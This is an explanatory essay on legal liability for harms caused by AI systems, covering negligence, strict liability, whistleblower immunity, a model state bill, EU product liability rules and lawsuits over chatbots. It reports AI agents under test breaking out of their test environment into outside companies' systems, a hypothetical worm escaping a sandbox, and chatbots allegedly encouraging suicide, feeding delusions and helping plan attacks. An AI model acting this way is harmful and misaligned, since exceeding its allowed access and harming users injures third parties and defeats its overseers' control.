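Making individual engineers personally liable has some appeal because they know the details best. An engineer who might have to pay for harm caused by a badly configured sandbox would probably check it twice. Civil engineers already sign their drawings and risk their licences on them.

But few engineers could pay for even a moderate disaster, and California generally requires employers to cover losses that staff incur in doing their jobs, so the company would usually end up paying for an honest mistake. The engineer would still bear any criminal liability and the damage to their career.

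Personal liability also discourages reports from the people who know most, because they often helped to create the problem. Katyal gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who said he came up with the idea of harvesting about 50 million Facebook profiles for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Wylie later exposed the scheme, which an outsider could not have described nearly as well, and risked liability for breaking confidentiality agreements.

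The 15 state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026 created a similar dilemma. They told it to preserve all material about staff who were involved in the Hugging Face hack or knew of it. They also demanded that no employee face retaliation for protected whistleblowing or for reporting harmful activities. Both requests are reasonable, but an engineer who had helped set up the test would see that the states were gathering evidence about the people involved while offering protection only against the employer, not against prosecution or a lawsuit by a victim.

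Suppose an engineer accidentally disabled a monitoring system, and would lose $500,000 if investigators proved it. The chance of that is 10% if the engineer keeps quiet and 90% if the engineer reports the problem. The expected losses are:

| Rule | Keep quiet | Report |
|---|---|---|
| No personal liability | $0 | $0 |
| Personal liability | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Personal liability, with immunity for reporters | $50,000 | $0 |

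In this example, which uses invented numbers, reporting costs the engineer an extra $400,000 on average under personal liability alone. Immunity removes that cost and makes silence more expensive than reporting. Competition authorities use the same incentive against cartels by offering immunity to the first company that confesses. In a milder version from aviation, US pilots who promptly report an accidental rule violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime.

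The whistleblower laws described earlier don't go this far. The EU Directive, for example, shields people from liability for making a protected disclosure and usually for obtaining the information, but not for their own part in the harm. Victims would lose little if immunity covered that part too, as long as the company stayed liable. The immunity would weaken the deterrent against carelessness, but only for engineers who expected to notice their mistakes and report them in time.

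Immunity shouldn't cover people who caused harm deliberately or who came forward only after investigators had identified them. It should also be much narrower for executives, since someone with the power to stop a dangerous release should stop it rather than report it afterwards. Immunity wouldn't prevent dismissal or blacklisting, so an engineer would also need protection from the employer.

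## Liability with and without fault

Even if individual engineers aren't liable for a harm, their company may be. Tort law, under which people sue over harm that isn't a breach of contract, has two main standards for when the company must pay. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Negligence already applies to AI developers, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). Strict liability for AI is still mostly a proposal.

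### What a victim has to prove

A victim who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. If an AI agent that runs a hospital's cooling system switches it off to save energy and the heat ruins $2 million of medicines, the hospital would have to prove all four to win a negligence claim against the developer.

Duty means that the developer owed the hospital reasonable care. This is easy to show, because everyone has a general duty to take care not to injure people or damage property that their work foreseeably puts at risk. The duty is much narrower for financial loss and emotional distress. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan would have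 courts extend the duty to cases where an AI agent does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it. New York's highest court took a similar step in 2023, when it let victims of a fraud sue the investment bank that employed the fraudster, because the bank knew or should have known of the risk.

Breach means the developer fell short of reasonable care, perhaps by never testing the agent on equipment that people's safety depends on. If most competitors run such tests, that is strong evidence of breach. Sometimes the accident itself is enough evidence of breach. Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow the same inference when, for example, a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been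 careful.

Causation means that the breach led to the loss. If the test the developer skipped would not have revealed the fault, skipping it did not cause the loss and the hospital's claim fails. Damage means a loss of a kind the law recognises, in this case the medicines. If a nurse had noticed the heat in time to save them, the hospital would have no claim, however careless the developer had been.

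### How much care is reasonable

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution whose burden, B, was less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Most precautions only reduce a risk, so P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

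Suppose a developer is deciding how long to delay a cybersecurity model for more testing. Every two weeks of delay costs it $15 million, and a criminal could use the model for an attack that does $5 billion of damage (all the numbers are invented). Testing finds weaknesses that the developer can fix, but it finds fewer as time goes on.

| Total delay | Remaining chance of the attack | Cost of the last two weeks (B) | Harm they avoid on average (P × L) | Does reasonable care require them? |
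|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | | | |
| 2 weeks | 1.2% | $15 million | 0.8% × $5 billion = $40 million | Yes |
| 4 weeks | 0.8% | $15 million | 0.4% × $5 billion = $20 million | Yes |
| 6 weeks | 0.6% | $15 million | 0.2% × $5 billion = $10 million | No |

Reasonable care therefore means a delay of four weeks. The last two of the six weeks should be judged separately, because they cost more than the harm they avoid, even though all six weeks together cost $45 million and avoid $70 million of harm.

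If the attack would instead do $50 billion of damage, the last two weeks would avoid $100 million of expected harm, and the developer should wait. The formula can thus require very expensive precautions against unlikely catastrophes, if someone can estimate the probabilities. Juries seldom do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

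### Abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities stay dangerous even when people do them carefully. A demolition company can follow every rule when blasting and still send a rock through a neighbour's roof. Courts call such activities abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, and apply strict liability to them. The neighbour has to prove that the blast caused the damage, but not that the company did anything wrong. Strict liability covers only harm that comes from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. If the company's truck runs someone over on the way to the site, ordinary negligence applies.

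According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts decide whether to apply strict liability to an activity by considering how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and how common it is. Frontier AI development is unusual, since only a few companies do it, and its risks may turn out to be very large. But courts rarely add to the list of activities subject to strict liability. They also usually refuse to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them, which is why it doesn't cover gun sales. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. A legislature could impose it by statute.

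### Care and activity

The economist Steven Shavell showed that negligence mainly affects how much care people take, while strict liability also affects how much of the risky activity they do.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at slightly greater risk, but few judges would let a jury find a careful driver negligent for taking the longer route. Under strict liability the driver would have to pay for any accident on those miles, and so would take the prettier route only if it was worth the added risk.

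The cybersecurity model works the same way. After four weeks of testing, there is still a 0.8% chance of an attack that causes $5 billion in harm, which is an expected loss of $40 million. Under negligence, a developer that has tested for four weeks has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if the attack happens, so it will release the model if it expects any profit. Under strict liability, it would still test for four weeks, because each step of testing reduces expected damages by more than it costs, but it would release the model only if it expected to earn more than $40 million.

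Suppose the developer expects to earn $30 million from a model after paying for the tests, and expects the release to cause $40 million in harm. It would release the model under negligence but not under strict liability. If nobody else benefits, strict liability gives the better result, because the release does $10 million more harm than good. But suppose the model also gives companies that never pay for it $25 million worth of protection against hackers. The release is now worth $30 million + $25 million − $40 million, or $15 million, and strict liability prevents it. Much of the dispute over AI liability depends on how large the benefits are to others who don't pay for the model.

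### Weil's argument for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the best-known case for applying strict liability to advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Training and deploying advanced AI creates risks for people who have no part in any sale, so the price of the product doesn't reflect those risks.
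2. Companies will take enough care only if they expect to pay for the harm they cause.
3. Negligence makes them pay only if a plaintiff can point to an established precaution that they left out. It rarely asks whether they should have built or released the system at all.
4. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so a company can take every established precaution and still leave a large risk.
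5. The companies understand their systems better than regulators or courts do, so they are best placed to decide what to do about that risk, including whether to wait.

Weil concludes that developers should pay for harm even when they followed best practice. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, he says he wants a company that isn't confident in a system to consider waiting six months for better tools to examine it. Because some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, he would add punitive damages (covered in a later section) in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse.

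The first premise is hard to dispute, and developers mostly accept the fourth. Weil quotes a letter in which Anthropic called AI safety "a nascent field" whose best practices are still a matter of original research. The second premise needs a qualification because companies respond to the risk they perceive, so the developer that most underestimates the danger may release its models most eagerly. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as a strong reason to add safety regulation. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, which would have a more cautious company, the insurer, price the risk.

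Ramakrishnan disputes the third premise. Courts sometimes find that a company was negligent in selling a product at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. A company that told a jury it had released a dangerous model without knowing how to control it would risk a larger damages award.

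He is right that the law allows a court to ask this. In the example, a court could apply the Hand formula to the release itself. Cancelling it would cost $30 million in profit and avoid $40 million of expected harm, so releasing the model would be negligent (leaving aside any benefit to others). But if the remaining chance of an attack were 0.5% instead of 0.8%, the expected harm would be $25 million and the release would be reasonable. No court could reliably tell those two probabilities apart. Under strict liability, a court wouldn't need to, because the developer would make the estimate beforehand and pay if it was wrong. The third premise is too strong as a statement of law, but Weil's practical point still holds for harms that looked unlikely at the time of release.

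### Objections and replies

Critics say strict liability acts as a tax on useful work. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. If developers had to pay in every such case, they would make their models refuse to discuss medicines, suicide or computer security far more often than is good for users. He thinks fear of liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market.

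Weil replies that strict liability discourages a release only when its risks come close to its benefits. But that is true only of benefits the developer can charge for, which is why strict liability blocked a useful release in the example. His better reply is that governments should subsidise the useful kinds of AI development directly, and Shavell takes the same view of useful activities in general. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised developer would gain by making its model refuse a risky question, since it would receive the subsidy either way. To prevent this, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers to particular users, which no agency could administer.

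Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument in this exchange about everyday harms, but his examples are much weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes. A rule that applies only after 100 deaths gives a developer little reason to avoid questions about painkiller doses. The remaining hard cases are dangerous abilities that also protect people. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help criminals attack a power company and help engineers defend it. Ramakrishnan expects the defensive benefits of releasing another such model to grow as these models spread, and strict liability would ignore those benefits.

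A second worry is that courts can't trace harm to a particular model. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that people whose bank passwords were stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved. This seriously limits both rules. Strict liability removes one step, since the victim has to show only that the model caused the harm, not that the developer's carelessness did. But it can also make tracing harder. If a company runs a model on its own servers, its logs record who used it and how, whereas an attacker who downloads the weights leaves no such record. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer can therefore reduce its exposure to liability by releasing the weights, which is riskier. Under negligence, a jury could hold that decision against the developer.

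Others object that if developers pay, the people who misuse their models escape blame. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued in 2024 that liability should fall on specific applications of a technology and not on the underlying model. But making a developer liable doesn't release the criminal, who can still go to prison. Where several parties are responsible, most states let the victim collect the full amount from any one of them, and that party can then recover a share from the rest. In practice the developer would often have to pay all the damages, because hackers are hard to find and can seldom pay billions of dollars. Whether that is fair depends on how easily the developer could have prevented the misuse. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and use as a weapon. That was a negligence case, so courts can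 hold careless developers liable in the same way without strict liability.

The last objection is that liability will make small developers give up and large ones move abroad. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, responds to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A law can largely spare small companies by covering only the largest training runs. Moving abroad is harder to prevent. Weil notes that a foreign developer would still be liable for harm it did in the United States, but concedes that victims might not be able to collect if it had few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. An American developer that sells mainly to Americans has less to gain from leaving, since it can't easily take its customers with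 it.

### The model bill of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a template that any state could adopt. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model is an abnormally dangerous activity when a frontier developer does it. A frontier developer is a company that passes SB 53's computing threshold and controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The developer is strictly liable for all catastrophic harm its model causes, and can't defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

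Harm counts as catastrophic if it includes any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The casualties can come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, and the property damage can add up over the same period. The bill therefore covers some cases that are hard to classify under SB 53's definition. Several hundred deaths from a chatbot's bad medical advice would count, even if each followed a different conversation. So would 200 deaths from a truck bomb, if the victims could show that the model's instructions caused them.

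The threshold has an odd effect on individual victims. If a developer's models kill 100 people in a year, no family has to prove fault, but if they kill 99, each family has to prove negligence or find some other basis for a claim. A family's rights would depend on how many other people had died, which it might not know for months. A threshold makes more sense for deciding which incidents a company must report than which victims it must compensate. But without one, all of Ramakrishnan's objections about everyday uses would apply to the bill.

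The bill is also less clear than its sponsor's description. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes frontier AI development as ultrahazardous only when it causes catastrophic harm. The bill's declaration contains no such limit, and another section preserves every other claim under state law. Someone with a smaller injury could therefore argue that the legislature had declared the activity abnormally dangerous and that the ordinary strict liability rule applied. If the institute wants a narrow law, it should put the limit in the declaration.

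A separate rule makes developers that release open weights strictly liable for any "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from the model, or from any model derived from it, within five years of release. If a company released weights in January 2028 and somebody used a modified copy to shut down a power grid in March 2033, the rule wouldn't apply. A time limit is sensible, because a model that is dangerous in 2028 may add little to what criminals can already do by 2033. But the word "foreseeable" brings back some of the argument that strict liability is meant to avoid. A developer could say that nobody would have expected a particular modification, and the court would need evidence of what its staff knew.

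The bill makes only frontier developers liable. It exempts independent deployers, businesses that build the model into their own products, distributors, cloud companies, end users, suppliers of tools and data, and accredited universities. All of them can still be liable under other laws, so a hospital that ignored warnings about a model could still face a negligence suit. The bill also voids contract terms that would make a customer cover the developer's liability. The institute argues that frontier developers use such terms to push the cost onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model.

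If two frontier developers contributed to a model, for example one by training it and the other by improving it, victims could collect the full amount from either. The state's attorney general could also seek up to $5 million per violation, with no maximum if the harm involves critical infrastructure.

### The 2026 intrusions under both rules

In 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents under test had entered outside companies' systems. Porcaro (2026) counts at least four breaches by OpenAI's models, including the Hugging Face hack, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. Anthropic (September 2026) described four cases involving its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet.

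The general danger was foreseeable in both companies' tests. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues had published a hypothetical case in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the test environment and spreads worldwide. They thought the researchers' company could be liable for negligence.

Anthropic's mistake looks like the easier one to prevent. Checking whether a test environment has a live connection might take an engineer a day and cost $2,000. If the check removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 million in damage, it would be worth $10,000. The check is worth more when the developer has told the model that its targets aren't real, because the model then has less reason to hold back.

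OpenAI could argue that no routine check would have found the unknown flaw through which its models escaped. A plaintiff would therefore probably focus on precautions that don't require knowing about the flaw, such as monitoring the agents closely enough to stop an attack within minutes.

The victims would have more trouble proving damage than fault. Porcaro considers the known data loss in the OpenAI case, which consisted of test answers, fairly harmless. Ramakrishnan describes an agent that repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, but the company still has to pay for an investigation. He concludes, citing a 2003 California Supreme Court decision, that tort law currently gives the company no remedy.

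Porcaro wants courts or legislatures to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous because of incidents like these. He concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injury and property damage, not data theft or financial loss. Removing the need to prove fault would therefore do little for a victim whose loss the law doesn't recognise. The table shows how the rules would treat three intrusions of increasing severity.

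| What the agent does | Negligence | Strict liability, if a court accepted it | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies test answers and causes an expensive investigation | Probably no claim, for lack of damage | Probably no claim, for the same reason | Doesn't apply |
| Destroys $20 million of equipment | Claim if the victim proves carelessness | Claim without proof of carelessness | Doesn't apply |
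| Shuts down a state's power grid for two days | Claim if the victims prove carelessness | Claim without proof of carelessness | Applies |

Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would help in the first row, because it covers AI behaviour that would be a crime if a human did it. For the intrusions that have happened, adopting this duty would matter more than switching to strict liability.

### When a warning becomes evidence

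Suppose an engineer emails a manager to say that the test machines can still reach the internet and that closing the connection would take two days. The manager runs the test anyway, and an agent destroys another company's equipment. The email would greatly help the other company's case because it shows that the developer knew of the danger, so the harm was foreseeable, and it identifies a precaution and its burden, the B in the Hand formula. It could also support punitive damages, since the developer ignored a known risk. A message complaining that the company doesn't care about safety would be much weaker evidence.

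Plaintiffs already rely on internal warnings. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. It also alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Ramakrishnan lists several other suits with similar claims. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. If the safety staff put their requests in writing, those messages may show which account is right.

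To avoid creating such evidence, a company may decide not to run a test whose result could hurt it in court, or tell staff to raise concerns by phone. Ramakrishnan says this pattern is familiar from lawsuits over toxic substances, and he expects it to be worse in AI, where no regulator makes developers test for most dangers. Companies that expect to ignore warnings have the strongest motive to keep them out of writing, because a record of an ignored danger could lose them the case, while a record of a danger they found and fixed helps to prove reasonable care.

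Strict liability would only partly remove a developer's incentive to hide warnings. The developer would owe compensation whether or not it knew of the danger, so it would gain less by hiding a warning. But the warning could still lead to punitive damages. The developer would also have more reason to avoid keeping records that show its model caused the harm, because the victim would have to prove little else. And it would lose one reason to keep good records, since evidence of careful testing would no longer be a defence.

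Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures require developers to investigate and document risks, and treat the documents as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan would make a developer pay extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the harm it had caused. Both proposals would expose developers to more liability if they stayed silent. In medicine, most US states instead keep hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors out of malpractice suits so that doctors will speak openly. A similar rule for AI would remove some of the best evidence in negligence cases. It would harm victims much less under strict liability, since they wouldn't need that evidence to win.

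A company also gains less from banning written warnings than its lawyers may hope, because an engineer who warned a manager by phone can testify about the call. Whistleblower protection makes that testimony more likely, because the engineer can first report the danger to an official and keep the job. A company that can't count on its staff to stay silent may as well have the warning in writing, along with a record of its response.

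## Defective products and proof of cause

Suppose a teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot. To win a negligence claim, the parents must show that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Product liability, a maker's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product, lets them concentrate on the chatbot itself. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

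- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. In AI, it might be a faulty installation that corrupts one hospital's copy of a model.
- A design defect affects every copy. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to agree with users so readily that it goes along with their delusions.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger, for example that a medical model sometimes invents doses.

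To decide whether a design is defective, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care. California also accepts proof that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on that test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Few people would expect a chatbot to encourage a suicide, even though most know that chatbots make mistakes.

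Manufacturing defects probably matter least in AI because most users of a hosted model get the same model, but plaintiffs still allege them. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes a suit against xAI that alleges all three kinds of defect. The plaintiff says xAI's chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She is suing only the company, not the users who asked for the images.

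### Are a chatbot's words a product?

Courts developed product liability for physical goods, and Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that they have hesitated to apply it to software. Chatbots raise a further problem because the harm often comes from what they tell people, and courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people nearly died after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a US appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. But the judges accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass.

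The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021, when it held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes.

A chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. It expresses ideas, but people also use it as a tool, and its developer decides how it behaves across millions of conversations. Plaintiffs therefore try to base their claims on its design. A petition filed with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, excessive agreement with users, and pressure to keep talking.

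This works well for some features, such as a missing age check or a failure to end a conversation with someone in crisis, because neither is an idea. It works less well for excessive agreement, which reaches the user only as words.

### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and an AI developer as its manufacturer. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction to that Directive, specifies that the Directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules unless an update or further learning changes it substantially.

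The Directive is less clear about text produced by software. Its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so a developer could compare its chatbot's medical advice to the horseradish column. The victim could reply that the defect is in the software that generated the advice. The victim's argument seems stronger, because under the preamble a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for harm that behaviour causes.

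A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can reasonably expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, including some misuse and the behaviour of children. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes would not be enough.

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the Directive helps them in several ways. If they present a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form and with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

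- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim has to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

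These rules make insiders' reports more useful to victims. An employee who reveals that a developer skipped a legally required test may give a victim enough evidence to ask for disclosure, or even for the court to presume a defect. Without such a report, a victim may not know enough to make a claim plausible.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Only individuals can claim compensation. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't qualify on their own. Hugging Face could not have used the Directive to recover the cost of investigating OpenAI's agents.

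For AI, the most important defence companies keep is the development risk defence, which applies if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. A developer might argue that no known test could have uncovered a model's dangerous behaviour. But the knowledge that counts includes what scientists learn while the manufacturer still controls the product. A developer that still hosts a model in 2028 probably can't rely on the limits of the tests available in 2026. It also can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if the cause was software it still controlled.

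Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and many were far behind in August. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and seven, including France and Ireland, that had taken only first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills in parliament and expected to adopt them in the autumn.

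A state that is late to transpose the Directive weakens its residents' rights, because a victim generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone. But courts must interpret existing national law to fit the Directive as far as they can, and the victim might be able to claim compensation from the state. National laws will also differ somewhat. For example, Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence.

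### The proposal the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier to connect the fault to the harm. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the victim sued.

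The proposal also included a presumption about causation. Suppose a company broke a safety duty meant to prevent a certain kind of harm, and its AI system then produced an output that caused such harm. If the breach had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did, though the company could have rebutted this.

These rules would have applied to any loss that national law recognised, including discrimination and losses to businesses. The product directive does not compensate a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system, or a hospital whose medicines spoil because an AI agent switches off the cooling. Both can still sue under national law, but without the help the proposal would have given them.

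### American suits over chatbots and deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after using the company's app, Character.AI, in which users talk to chatbots that play characters. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists her claims, which included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive business practices. She also sued the founders and Google, which had rehired them, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

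In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim that the app's design was defective, rejecting what Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) calls a "categorical argument" about software. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned the app itself, not the ideas expressed in it. She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, leaving that question open. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she didn't decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

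No jury decided those questions either. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The settlements left the ruling as an early decision by one trial judge, which other courts don't have to follow.

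*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, who began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and killed himself the following April, aged 16. According to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and instructed him in self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

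In February 2026 a California judge joined *Raine* and eleven other suits into one coordinated proceeding, although Adam's father had opposed this. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge took over, but made no other rulings. Plaintiffs were still filing new suits in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to be added to the proceeding.

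They also describe suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, and they cite whistleblowers as evidence that the company should have known about the dangers.

In one of the coordinated cases, the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. His estate sued separately in federal court, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop that suit.

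| Case | Allegation | What a court has decided | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The app's design contributed to a boy's suicide | The design claim could go ahead | Settlement agreed, January 2026 |
| *Raine* and the cases joined to it | ChatGPT encouraged suicides and delusions | One judge should handle them together | Pending, October 2026 |
| Soelberg estate's federal suit | ChatGPT fed delusions behind a murder and suicide | The suit can continue beside the state case | Pending |
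| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan his attack | No reported decision on OpenAI's request for dismissal | Pending, October 2026 |

### Did the model cause the harm?

Even if a product is defective, the victim has to show that the defect caused the harm. American courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defect, and whether this type of harm was a foreseeable result. If two causes would each have been enough on their own, courts may replace the first question with whether the defect was a substantial factor.

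A crime or suicide complicates the second question because another person chose to act. Courts traditionally held that such a deliberate act broke the chain of causation. Many now make an exception if the act is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a security company that leaves a warehouse unlocked can be liable for a theft even though the thief chose to steal.

The Florida State University case raises all of these issues. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that Vandana Joshi is suing OpenAI over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba, one of two people killed in the April 2025 shooting. According to state authorities, ChatGPT told the gunman when and where he would find the most victims and which gun and ammunition to use. In a statement quoted by Legal Reader, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers that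 "could be found broadly across public sources" and did not encourage violence.

That reply is weaker on causation than it sounds. A court would ask what the gunman would have done without ChatGPT, not what he could have found with enough effort. He might well have attacked the university anyway, but the legal question is what caused Chabba's death, not whether a similar attack was likely. If ChatGPT's answer led him to choose a particular time and place, Chabba might have survived an attack at another hour.

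OpenAI has a better argument on foreseeability. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's position that the gunman's plans were unknowable to it and that the law did not oblige it to alert anyone. Thousands of students might innocently ask when a campus building is busiest, but the question is more worrying from someone who has also asked about ammunition and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. The case may therefore depend on whether OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to recognise the pattern. Joshi can cite the Florida ruling on stolen anthrax, although anthrax is much harder to obtain than information about a student union's hours.

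OpenAI also raises a free speech defense, which Joshi disputes in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The argument that the same help was available elsewhere is weaker against a newer suit. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, that suit alleges that ChatGPT drew up a "personalized plan" for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband. She could not have found a plan made for her own circumstances on a public website.

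When a model supplies only part of the help, the but-for test can produce strange results. Suppose 100 people attempt similar attacks with a model's help and 80 succeed (the numbers are invented). Some of the 80 would have succeeded using websites alone. Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, so each victim must show a better than 50% chance that the attack would have failed without the model.

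| Attacks that would have succeeded anyway | Extra attacks because of the model | Chance that the model made the difference in any one attack | Attacks the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% | 80 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5% | 0 |

In the first row, the developer pays for 30 attacks too many, and in the second it pays nothing for the 30 attacks its model made possible. The calculation assumes that victims know nothing specific about their own attacker. A log showing that the attacker was stuck for weeks until the model corrected an error would be far better evidence than the average, so victims need access to these logs.

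Under the EU Directive, a third party's act, even a crime, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product is defective. The victim still has to show that the defect caused the harm, with the help of the Directive's presumptions.

### Modified models and the model product liability bill

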